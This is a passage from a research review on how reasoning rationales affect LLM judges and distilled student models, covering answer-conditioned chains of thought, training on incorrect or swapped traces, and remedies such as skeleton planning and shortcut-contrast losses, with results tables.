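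*No Free Labels* has the most direct evidence on rationales, because its references include worked reasoning and its grading considers the steps. Annotators were to mark a response wrong if its final answer agreed with the reference but its intermediate steps did not. Under that rule, a judge given the Ecuador rationale as its reference would have to reject the Peru one. The fall in kappa from 0.69 to 0.21 shows that a wrong worked solution can badly damage grading, but it does not separate the effect of false steps from that of a false conclusion.

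None of these experiments separately tests references that have a right final answer but an invalid step before it, which a correctness filter lets through. Such a reference should do little harm if the judge grades only final answers. If the judge grades steps, the harm depends on whether it notices the invalid one, and comparing the reference's final answer with its own won't help, because the two match. Researchers could measure this harm with the original and corrected rationales for Humanity's Last Exam.

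### How reasoning affects the judge's verdict

The rationale that a judge writes before grading can also sway its verdict. Asking for one is common and has improved reliability in ordinary question-answering tests. Lee and colleagues found that it could make GPT-4o either more or less faithful to the reference, depending on how badly the model and the reference conflicted.

After plausible swaps, writing out its reasoning helped GPT-4o on all four datasets. The loss of accuracy shrank from 22.0 to 17.8 points on SciQ, and from 10.9 to 2.3 on PopQA, a set of questions about people and other entities. After random swaps, the loss on SciQ grew with written reasoning from 48.7 to 66.2 points, and only the loss on PopQA fell, from 27.1 to 15.7. Sampling several chains of reasoning and taking a majority vote did not fix the problem with random swaps.

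To see what went wrong, they read the reasoning in 50 random-swap cases where GPT-4o had followed the reference under the standard prompt but departed from it after reasoning. In all 50, GPT-4o used outside knowledge to override the reference. In the Mowgli case, it identified the reference as incorrect, noted that the response repeated it, and rejected the response for giving the wrong enemy. GPT-4o was right about the book, but it did not answer the question in the grading instructions. The sample included only cases where the verdict had changed for the worse, so it helps explain the failure but cannot show how common it is.

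Models trained to reason before answering generally did better. On SciQ with randomly swapped references, the ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B was 49.3 percent accurate and the reasoning version 85.2 percent. For the smaller Qwen-3-4B, accuracy rose only from 54.7 to 58.3 percent, because the reasoning version accepted answers that matched the false reference but also kept accepting the true ones. The ordinary and reasoning versions differ in their training as well as in how much they write before a verdict, so the improvement may not come from the longer reasoning.

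## Training on rationales written toward a known answer

A student model learns to imitate the rationales it is trained on, whereas a model judge only reads them as references. How a model wrote a rationale can therefore matter in training even when the final answer is right. The best evidence comes from comparing students trained on rationales written with the answer given to students trained on rationales written without it, for the same problems.

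### One change to the prompt

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee and colleagues ran this comparison in four steps.

1. Qwen3-8B wrote rationales for a set of math problems from two prompts. One contained only the problem. The other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it.
2. After applying a correctness filter, the researchers kept the 935 problems that still had a rationale from both prompts.
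3. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the answer-blind rationales and another on the answer-conditioned ones, with identical settings.
4. Both students then took the same tests, with no answers in the prompt.

The table's scores are percentages averaged over three training runs. The programming scores come from a separate pair of Qwen3-8B students trained on solutions to 379 programming problems. For these problems, the "answer" in the prompt was a reference solution, and a solution counted as correct if it passed its tests.

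| Test | Answer-blind student | Answer-conditioned student | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad-level math) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 68.3 | 58.8 | 9.5 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 54.8 | 54.0 | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 37.6 | 40.2 | −2.6 |

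Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 on MATH-500 before training on rationales. Training on its own answer-blind rationales left that score unchanged, while training on answer-conditioned ones lowered it by 16 points. The drop was zero on the easiest MATH-500 problems and about 20 points on the hardest. AIME has only 60 problems, but the gap there was at least 26 points in every run.

Neither multiple-choice difference is distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because these tests require choosing an option, not deriving an answer. That may be right, but the model may also have reasoned less on the multiple-choice tests. Their untrained model scored only 41.9 on GPQA-Diamond, whereas Peng and colleagues measured 58.1 for Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on. Peng and colleagues found that training on answer-conditioned rationales lowered the GPQA-Diamond score to 49.5, but they had no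 answer-blind student for comparison.

Brevity does not explain the penalty, although the answer-conditioned rationales were about 5,800 characters shorter on average. Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind rationale to the length of its answer-conditioned partner, kept the correct answer, and trained a new student on the shortened rationales. That student scored 95.0 on MATH-500.

The model could solve all 935 problems unaided, so the main comparison measures the harm from showing it answers it did not need. Developers usually show the answer after a failed attempt, as in the self-taught reasoner. Lee and colleagues imitated this by adding hinted rationales for failed problems to an answer-blind training set. The hinted text made up 46 percent of the combined set, and the MATH-500 score fell from 95.2 to 91.2. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a weaker model with more room to improve, it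 fell from 92.2 to 90.7. In both cases, any benefit from the additional problems was smaller than the harm from their hinted rationales.

### The mismatch between training and use

The answer-conditioned student trains on rationales written from both the question and the answer, P(R | Q, A), but must later write them from the question alone, P(R | Q). A writer who knows the answer can open with "It must be the Pacific, because Peru is on the west coast of South America". A student that learns this pattern will also state an answer before giving reasons, but it will be guessing because it hasn't been given the answer.

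The notation needs some care, because Bayes' rule gives

P(R | Q, A) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R) / P(A | Q).

Read literally, the right-hand side describes rationales written without seeing the answer, reweighted by their chance of ending at A. Sampling without the answer and then filtering for correctness produces exactly that distribution. If a model responded to a visible answer in this ideal way, the two training sets would be statistically alike and there would be no penalty. The mismatch arises because a model writes a different kind of text when it is given an answer and asked to justify it, so the size of the mismatch can depend on the wording of the prompt.

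The answer-conditioned student produced no usable answer within the length limit on 7.4 percent of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4 percent for the answer-blind student. On problems where both students finished, it was 9.5 points less accurate. It had trained on shorter rationales but wrote longer ones at test time, about 17,900 characters compared with 13,900. Lee and colleagues infer that it had not learned to search for an unknown answer and so kept writing without converging on one.

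### Changing the instruction

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of seeing the answer from the effect of being told to argue toward it by keeping the answer in the prompt and changing only the instruction. When they told the model to derive the result from scratch and reveal the answer at the end, the penalty on MATH-500 fell from 16.2 points to 4.3. With two neutral instructions, which they call "final-check" and "out-of-band", it fell to 1.3 and 0.7. They conclude that the instruction to argue toward the answer causes most of the penalty and that seeing the answer accounts for only about one point.

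The last two penalties may be slightly too low. The researchers trained those students with a different memory-saving method, and the one answer-blind student they trained that way scored 96.2, not 95.1. Measured against that score, the penalties would be 2.5 and 1.9 points, still a small part of the original 16.2.

### Answers that come too early

The *answer-first rate* is the share of rationales that mention the correct answer in the first fifth of their reasoning. It was 26.6 percent for the answer-blind rationales, 47.4 percent for the answer-conditioned ones, and 36.0 percent with the instruction to derive first. An answer-blind rationale can also reach the answer early if the problem is easy, so the differences between the rates are more informative than any single rate.

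Lee and colleagues then split the 935 answer-conditioned rationales into 438 that gave the answer early and 497 that did not, and trained a student on each group. As controls, they trained two more students on the answer-blind rationales for the same problems. In one run, the student trained on the early-answer group scored 64.2, compared with 94.0 for its control. The student trained on the other group scored 86.2, compared with 94.8 for its control. Discarding early-answer rationales would therefore avoid much of the drop in score, but training on the remaining ones still left the student 8.6 points below its control.

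They also deleted the line where the answer first appeared in each early rationale, typically 1.4 percent of the text, and trained on the rest. The score rose from 64.2 to 88.8. This is evidence against the idea that the whole rationale is a justification worked backward from the answer, since the remaining text was reasonably good training material. They did not check whether the steps were valid.

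### Eight models

Lee and colleagues repeated the main comparison with seven other models, each trained on its own rationales. The second column shows how many percentage points the answer-first rate rose when the model saw the answer.

| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Penalty on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 7.3 |
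| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 8.8 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 16.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 29.8 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.96, but with eight models the 95 percent interval runs from 0.79 to 0.99. For four of the models, the researchers predicted the penalty before testing the students, and their largest error was 5.4 points. Before paying for any training, a developer could therefore screen a teacher by generating a small sample of rationales with and without the answer.

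The screen can fail at the extremes. Phi-4-reasoning had the largest rise, 45.5 points, but both of its students fell below 5 percent accuracy, so the researchers excluded it. A small penalty also doesn't mean the training is safe, since the distilled Llama model fell from 77.8 to 65.8 even with answer-blind rationales.

Answer-conditioned rationales can also harm a student from a different model family. Training on rationales from Llama-Nemotron-8B lowered a Qwen3-8B student's score by 14.8 points, and training on those from GLM-Z1-9B lowered it by 10.2.

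### Three measures of dependence on the answer

Peng and colleagues studied answer-conditioning where the answer is usually a whole response. They took real user queries from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had Qwen3-Max write and refine a response to each. They then had another model reconstruct reasoning that could have led to that response. They measured in three ways how strongly each rationale R depended on the response A.

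*Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the rationale:

A_lex = Σ idf(w) · min(tf_R(w), tf_A(w)) / Σ idf(w) · tf_A(w).

The sums are over content words that appear in the answer but not in the question. The terms tf_R and tf_A count how often a word occurs in the rationale and the answer, respectively, and idf gives rare words more weight.

*Trajectory anchoring* is how much the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token, averaged over positions in the rationale:

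A_traj = average of [ H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far) ].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. To save computation, they measured it at five points in each rationale.

*Probabilistic anchoring* is how much easier the answer is to predict after reading the rationale:

A_prob = [ ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q) ] / [ −ℓ(A | Q) ],

limited to values between 0 and 1, where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

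The rationale "Machu Picchu is in Peru. Peru's coast lies on the Pacific" has a lexical anchoring of 1 when the answer is "Pacific", because it contains the answer's only content word. If a model without the answer is evenly split between "Pacific" and "Atlantic" just before the last word, it has one bit of uncertainty there. Seeing the answer removes nearly all of it, so this position adds about one bit to the trajectory average. If the question alone gives "Pacific" a probability of one quarter, a hint that raised it to one half would score 0.5 on probabilistic anchoring. This rationale would score close to 1 because it states the answer.

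High lexical or probabilistic anchoring is not necessarily a fault, because any sound derivation makes its conclusion easier to predict and often states it. An empty rationale would score zero on both measures. Trajectory anchoring captures the mismatch more directly, because it compares the same text with and without access to the answer.

### Telling the model to hide the answer

To keep the model from revealing the answer in its reasoning, Peng and colleagues tried a prompt that forbids this three times, and a harsher one that threatens punishment by "the Almighty Ruler". They report the results on a scale where text written without seeing the answer sets the low end and 50 is the median of the four methods they compared.

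The bans lowered lexical anchoring slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2 and 40.5, but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5 and 52.7. The rationales mentioned the answer less, but their generation depended on it more. The researchers suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it, much as people told not to think of a white bear keep thinking of one. They have not tested this hypothesis by examining the model's internals.

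The evidence for the increase is fairly thin. Those figures come from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, while on Qwen3-8B trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8 and 50.4. An earlier measure appeared to show the same effect, but most of it disappeared when the researchers recalibrated against answer-blind text, and they dropped the measure. It is safer to conclude that the bans fail to make the reasoning independent of the answer.

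Qwen3-8B students trained on the censored rationales did slightly better on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests. But their scores on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, fell from 38.2 to 35.5 in one case and 33.0 in the other.

### Planning with a skeleton

Peng and colleagues instead have the model follow a *skeleton*, a list of steps that it writes before the rationale. Each step has a function, such as planning, retrieving, inferring or checking, and a short description without results. A step might be "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". For the Machu Picchu question, the skeleton could be "recall which country contains the site, then find which ocean lies on its coast". The model then writes the full rationale from the skeleton. The answer remains in the prompt at both stages.

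Skeletons lowered all three measures, with trajectory anchoring falling from 47.5 to 33.3. Students trained on the resulting rationales also performed better. After training on 100,000 rationales, Qwen3-8B scored 56.3 on ArenaHard when the rationales were written with skeletons and 50.8 when they were written with the ordinary answer-conditioned prompt.

A second version first fine-tunes the teacher to write in this format, and its student reached 59.5. Some of that additional gain may come from Qwen3-Max, a stronger model that wrote the reasoning in the teacher's training examples, rather than from the skeletons. The comparison between 50.8 and 56.3 better isolates the effect of the skeletons because the same model wrote both sets of rationales.

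On difficult math, skeletons made the drop in scores smaller but did not prevent it. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0 on AIME 2025 before this training, and its students scored 33.3 with the ordinary prompt, 40.0 with skeletons and 44.2 with the fine-tuned teacher. Peng and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the training data, which had little competition-level math. No answer-blind student was tested on AIME 2025, so it is unclear how much of the 37-point drop with the ordinary prompt came from showing the answer.

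A smaller experiment with 16,000 queries did include answer-blind rationales. Models trained on them scored 45.2 on ArenaHard, compared with 44.0 for models trained on ordinary answer-conditioned rationales. With Kimi2.5 as the teacher, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4, respectively. The penalty for conditioning on the answer thus seems much smaller for open-ended requests than the one Lee and colleagues found for math, though the final responses in the two training sets may also have differed.

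### Learning from expert solutions

Answer-blind generation cannot help with a problem that the model never solves. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) uses 417 AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to solve in 32 attempts each. Human solutions were available, but training directly on them made the model worse. People skip steps that a reader can fill in, and they write in a style unlike the model's own reasoning.

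The researchers therefore gave the model each human solution and asked it to write out the reasoning in full. This fills the gaps but introduces a new kind of error, which they call a rationalization shortcut. In one example, the model derives a result with an irrational part and ignores that part to reach the known answer.

Their training method tries to avoid teaching these shortcuts. It uses two frozen copies of the original model. One, the teacher, sees the full human solution. The other sees only the final answer and a list of intermediate results, so it tends to jump from one number to the next. The student learns to predict tokens as the teacher does and to differ from the copy that jumps:

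loss = D(student ‖ teacher) − γ · D(student ‖ shortcut copy).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The value of γ was 0.1. A token becomes less likely if the shortcut copy gives it a high probability but the teacher does not.

On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 hard problems, the share solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 41 to 46 percent. Without the second term, the contrast with the shortcut copy, it was 44 percent, a difference of only two problems. Training the student to imitate the shortcut copy lowered the share to 38 percent, which supports the claim that such text is harmful. The success rate on a single attempt barely changed on BeyondAIME, from 4.1 to 4.3 percent, and fell on AIME from 9.8 to 8.8 percent. Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at math, did not improve.

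Mendes and colleagues had more trouble with models trained to reason at length, which kept referring to the reference solution even when told not to. For these models, the student proposes each token, and the teacher replaces any token to which it assigns too low a probability. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) reports the same kind of leak in medicine. When a model could see the grading rubric, 70 to 73 percent of its reasoning texts mentioned the rubric. The remedy was to compute the training loss only on the final response, which improved scores.

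*Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) limits how strongly a teacher with privileged information can influence the student and how far the student's predictions drift during training. Limiting the teacher's influence token by token alone recovered little accuracy on unfamiliar problems.

### Choosing a remedy

The remedies are hard to rank because researchers tested them on different tasks. For each remedy, the table compares the model trained with it to a model trained the same way without it, and to the untrained model.

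| Remedy | Test | Without remedy | With remedy | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate without the answer | MATH-500 | 78.9 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Show the answer but ask for a derivation first | MATH-500 | 78.9 | 90.7 | 95.2 |
| Delete the line that first states the answer (early-answer rationales only) | MATH-500 | 64.2 | 88.8 | 95.2 |
| Write a skeleton first | AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 70.0 |
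| Train against a shortcut copy | BeyondAIME, 128 attempts | 44.0 | 46.0 | 41.0 |

For math and code problems that the model can solve, leaving out the answer is both the simplest and the best choice. Skeletons are more useful for open-ended requests, where a developer has a good response but no program to check new ones. Training against shortcuts is the only method in the table designed for problems the model can't solve, and it requires expert solutions and a fairly capable model.

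Showing the model the answer can still help when the prompt supplies the relevant facts. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue's multi-hop questions with the evidence in the prompt. Training on the model's own correct rationales gave 42.6 percent exact matches on new MuSiQue questions, while a recipe in the style of the self-taught reasoner, which gives the answer as a hint, reached 51.0 percent. The hinted recipe also did better on two other multi-hop sets, but worse on a long-document reading test. The trained model still has the evidence at test time, so it has less to search for. The hinted recipe can also cover questions that the model had failed, which may account for some of the gain.

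Li and colleagues got a better result, 58.4 percent, by using the answer more sparingly. A teacher was given the answer only when repairing a failed draft, and a frozen copy of the student had to recover the correct answer using the rewritten rationale. That copy also had the evidence, so passing this check does not prove that the steps are valid.

### Instruction or visibility

Lee and colleagues mainly blame the instruction to argue toward the answer, while Peng and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the visible answer. Their experiments conflict less than their explanations. Peng and colleagues' baseline prompt contains a solution followed by a request for the reasoning "leading to your solutions", so the model both sees the answer and is told to justify it. Lee and colleagues tested these two factors separately, but their math prompts showed only a final answer, which gives a model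 little to copy.

Training a model on responses written with a full solution in view can harm it even when the instruction is neutral. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B a complete correct solution and told it only to solve the original question correctly. They then trained the model on 800 correct responses produced this way. Its MATH-500 score fell from 92.2 to 65.5, compared with 90.9 after training on 800 responses written without seeing the answer.

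The responses written with a full solution in view were about 2,000 tokens long, compared with 12,000 for the answer-blind ones. In a test on 100 problems, they contained about 9 words such as "wait" and "maybe" per response, compared with 183 in the answer-blind ones. Kim and colleagues argue that such words help a model notice and correct its mistakes. When the model was shown only the short final write-up of a solution, without the long reasoning before it, it went back to writing about 12,000 tokens, with 160 of these words. The study had no length-matched control for the trained students, so some of the damage may come from training on shorter responses.

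Both explanations could therefore be right under different conditions. If the prompt shows only a number, whether the model still works out the problem may depend on the instruction. If the prompt shows a full solution or a long response, the model can skip that work regardless of the instruction.

An experiment could test this by having a teacher model write rationales for the same problems when given only the problem, the problem with its final answer, or the problem with a full solution. When the teacher is given an answer or solution, half of the prompts would use a neutral instruction and half would ask it to argue toward what it was given. Separate student models would then be trained on each set of rationales. If the instruction is the main cause, students trained on the neutral rationales should perform about as well as the student whose teacher was given only the problem, even when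 their own teacher was given a full solution. If access to the answer is the main cause, students trained on the neutral rationales should perform worse as the teacher is given more.

The skeleton method allows another test, in which the answer is removed from the prompt once the skeleton is complete, so that the model writes from P(R | Q, S), where S is the skeleton. Peng and colleagues did not run this test. If the answer's visibility matters in itself, removing it should produce better students than the current method does. Their code repository, *SSR*, provides the prompts, the scoring programs and a public set of 16,000 examples, so other researchers could run the test without rebuilding the pipeline.

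## Training on incorrect or irrelevant reasoning

Training on answer-conditioned rationales can harm a student model even when every final answer is right. But in other experiments, students trained on rationales with wrong answers or about a different problem often answered new questions about as well as students trained on correct rationales.

### Training only on wrong answers

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 math problems without seeing the answers. A program checked the final answers and sorted the 48,000 solutions into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect ones. Yu and colleagues then trained one copy of each student model on the correct solutions and another on the incorrect ones, which a correctness filter would have discarded.

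The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five math benchmarks. The last column compares the improvement from incorrect solutions with the improvement from correct ones.

| Student | Before training | Trained on correct solutions | Trained on incorrect solutions | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 102% |
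| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 79% |

Across these students and two training objectives, the students trained on incorrect solutions reached 97.7 percent of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. Their improvement from training was 94.7 percent as large, which is a fairer measure because it excludes what the models could already do. The Llama model did worse than average, with an improvement about a fifth smaller when trained on incorrect solutions in the runs shown here.

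The results were similar outside mathematics. On average across MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond and the programming test LiveCodeBench, the students trained on incorrect math solutions scored between 0.9 points lower and 1.6 points higher than the others. Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions instead of math. It scored 44.6 on the math benchmarks after training on correct rationales and 43.7 after training on incorrect ones. With Google's Gemma 3 as the teacher, the scores were 38.5 and 38.4.

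Adding incorrect solutions to the training data helped when correct ones were scarce. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 20.4 percent after training on 512 correct solutions, and 26.4 percent after training on the same solutions plus five times as many incorrect ones. Some of that gain may come from longer training, because every run made 15 passes over its data and the larger set was six times the size. The benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew.

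The incorrect solutions also come mostly from harder problems, so the students trained on them saw harder material, which may have made up for some of the errors. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports a related effect of filtering for correctness. Only 421 of 1,000 reasoning texts had a correct answer, and keeping only those removed many of the long, exploratory texts on difficult problems. The standard deviation of text length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300.

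Filtering out incorrect rationales can still help. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter student learned from a smaller teacher. The student scored 53.5 percent after training on only correct rationales, compared with 50.0 percent after training on unfiltered ones and 50.3 percent after training on only incorrect ones.

### How wrong an incorrect rationale is

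One problem is to compute the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004. Almost everything cancels, leaving 2008/4, or 502. One incorrect solution in the training data cancels the terms correctly but numbers the fractions from 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their incorrect solutions are near-correct in this way and that their conclusion applies mainly to such local errors.

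A rough calculation shows how few errors there could be. Suppose that each solution has 20 steps, that each step goes wrong independently with probability *e*, and that any error spoils the answer. Since 46 percent of the solutions were correct,

(1 − *e*)²⁰ = 0.46,

which gives *e* ≈ 3.8 percent. The incorrect solutions would then contain about 1.4 errors each, for a step error rate of 7 percent. In other words, 93 percent of the steps in the "incorrect" training set would be right. The real rate could be higher, especially on hard problems, but a wrong final answer reveals very little about it.

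In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read ten solutions with incorrect final answers and ten with correct ones from each of two teacher models. Of the solutions with incorrect answers, six from the first teacher and seven from the second had only minor problems. Of those with correct answers, four from the first and two from the second were fundamentally flawed. One of the flawed solutions counted some ways of choosing four courses more than once but still arrived at the keyed answer of 9.

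They also measured how accuracy changed as the reasoning got worse. Gemma-2-2B solved 23 percent of MATH-500 after training on correct solutions from a larger model and 19 percent after training on wrong-answer solutions. They then had the larger model write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with the correct ones. Accuracy was 18 percent when a quarter of the training solutions were completely flawed, 14 percent at half, 12 percent at three quarters, and 8 percent when all of them were. Compared with training on correct solutions, training on ordinary wrong-answer solutions lowered accuracy about as much as making a quarter of the solutions completely flawed. Training only on completely flawed solutions left the model below the 12 percent it had scored before training.

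Wrong-answer solutions did much more harm on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B scored 36 percent after training on correct solutions and 16 percent after training on incorrect ones. Chandra and colleagues point out that the task needs a precise sequence of operations, so a model may learn less from a nearly correct solution.

Their most surprising result is that Gemma-2-2B scored higher on GSM8K after training on a model's solutions that reached wrong answers (40 percent) than after training on human solutions (29 percent). They think model-written text is easier for another model to learn from because it resembles what the student would write. In support of this, having a model paraphrase the human solutions to MATH problems raised the student's MATH-500 score from 17 to 20 percent. These scores come from the best point in each training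 run, and the gain on MATH-500 amounts to only 15 problems.

Errors that researchers insert deliberately can be far more damaging. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, found six common types of error in a small model's own solutions, then wrote a program to insert them into GSM8K's human-written ones. In one problem, a step that should double 6 doubles 8 instead, and the program carries the mistake forward, changing the final answer from 18 to 24. They trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 and counted a test problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Training on the original solutions gave a score of 43.6 percent, compared with an average of 13.8 percent when every training solution contained an error.

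That average combines the effects of faulty reasoning and faulty answers. The versions that did the least harm had wrong reasoning but the right final answer, which the researchers had put back, while those that did the most had correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer. A student model that imitates the latter learns to give final answers that contradict its reasoning, which is enough to ruin its score.

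### Habits of reasoning

Yu and colleagues explain their results with what they call the behavioural hypothesis. On this view, a student mainly learns how to organise a solution, for example by breaking a problem into parts and carrying a derivation through, and applies these habits to knowledge it already has. The incorrect solution to the cancellation problem demonstrates nearly all of these habits as well as a correct one would. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) had similarly concluded, in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, that the structure of long reasoning texts matters far more than the content of individual steps.

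To test the hypothesis, Yu and colleagues tested students on the problems they had trained on. A student that had memorised wrong solutions should do badly on these. Instead, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 13.1 to 34.6 percent after training on incorrect solutions, nearly as much as the 36.4 percent it reached after training on correct ones. The student did not simply learn the errors, but this may be because it could see up to 16 incorrect solutions to the same problem, which probably gave several different answers rather than one it could memorise.

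They also trained Qwen3-8B-Base only on 444 problems that it had already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. It improved about as much as it did after training on 3,000 random problems. The model had little to learn about the answers to those 444 problems, so this is good evidence that the improvement came from something other than learning answers. The result doesn't show whether the model learned habits of reasoning or simpler changes, such as writing longer solutions or stating the answer in the expected format.

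Misra and colleagues found that format alone can matter a great deal when reinforcement learning follows. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right final answer. Students that had learned from corrupted solutions recovered to about 60 percent, roughly the same as those trained on the original solutions. A student that started with just eight three-line examples of false arithmetic, such as 655 + 115 = 26, reached 69.3 percent, compared with 35.0 percent for reinforcement learning with no prior examples.

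The eight examples taught the model where to put its reasoning and its answer, but nothing true about arithmetic. Reinforcement learning then supplied the missing information because it used the correct answer key throughout. Misra and colleagues suggest that developers who plan to follow with reinforcement learning may not need to filter their training rationales as strictly. The evidence comes from one small model and grade-school problems, and a developer without a reliable answer key couldn't count on the same recovery.

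### Traces from another maze

In the maze experiments of Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, the final answers in the training data were always correct, but some of the reasoning had nothing to do with the problem. The task was to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. The written reasoning, or trace, was a log of A*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A* explores the cell *n* with the lowest value of

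*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g* is the number of moves from the start and *h* is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. Since the rules are exact, a program can check every line of a trace.

They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model learned from the correct path alone, and another from a correct trace followed by the path. A third learned from swapped data, in which each maze kept its own correct path but came with the trace from a different maze. The table shows the percentage of new mazes each model solved.

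| Training data | Loop-free mazes (Wilson's algorithm) | Loop-free mazes (depth-first search) | Cave-like mazes | Randomly placed walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, path only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

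Training on traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10 to about 80 percent, and it made little difference whether the traces matched their mazes or were swapped with traces from other mazes. On mazes with randomly placed walls, training on swapped traces worked clearly better. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, so they succeeded only at producing the final path.

In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy fell as the share of swapped traces rose, then recovered until the model trained only on swapped traces matched or beat the one trained only on correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning. One possible reason is that a model trained only on swapped traces can learn to ignore the trace and work out the path from the maze, while a model trained on correct traces relies on its trace,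 so a mistake there can lead to a wrong path. Mixed data may keep the model from learning either approach reliably.

### When the trace has to be right

Swapped traces were much less useful in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), which used iGSM, a program that generates grade-school math problems and records which quantities a solution needs. In one problem, the task is to find the number of organs in a salt marsh, given facts such as the number of manatees in each marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The trace calculates the number of manatees (21) and the number of organs in each manatee (16), then multiplies them to get 14, the remainder when 336 is divided by 23.

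Each model had 124 million parameters and was trained from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations. The tests also included longer problems. A model that always answers zero would score about 15 percent.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
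| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None (answer only) | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model trained on swapped traces solved 82 percent of the problems within the training range. The traces don't account for this accuracy, since the model trained on answers alone solved 88 percent. Both did well on short problems, which a model can apparently solve without useful written steps. At 15 operations, they were little better than the model that always answers zero, whereas the model trained on correct traces was almost perfect. Matching the swapped traces to the number of operations in the problem made no real difference.

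Shuffling text did less harm, but it is also a milder kind of damage. Shuffling the first 10 percent of sentences put their tokens in random order and left the rest of the trace unchanged. The names and numbers were still there, as were the later steps that used them. Accuracy dropped steadily as more of the trace was shuffled.

It isn't clear why unrelated traces helped so much in mazes and not at all here, though the two studies used different tasks and model sizes. The grade-school results do show that a high average score can hide a dependence on correct reasoning if most of the test problems are easy.

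### Mixed results in question answering

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared training with correct rationales, incorrect rationales and no rationales on three sets of questions about supplied text. One question asks where Morus Hasratyan worked while also employed at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The correct rationale identifies the relation between the two periods as "during" and quotes the relevant fact, that Hasratyan worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect rationale names the wrong relation and quotes an irrelevant fact. The final answer in the training data is the museum whether the rationale is correct, incorrect or absent.

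| Dataset and student | No rationale | Correct rationales | Incorrect rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | **63.9** |
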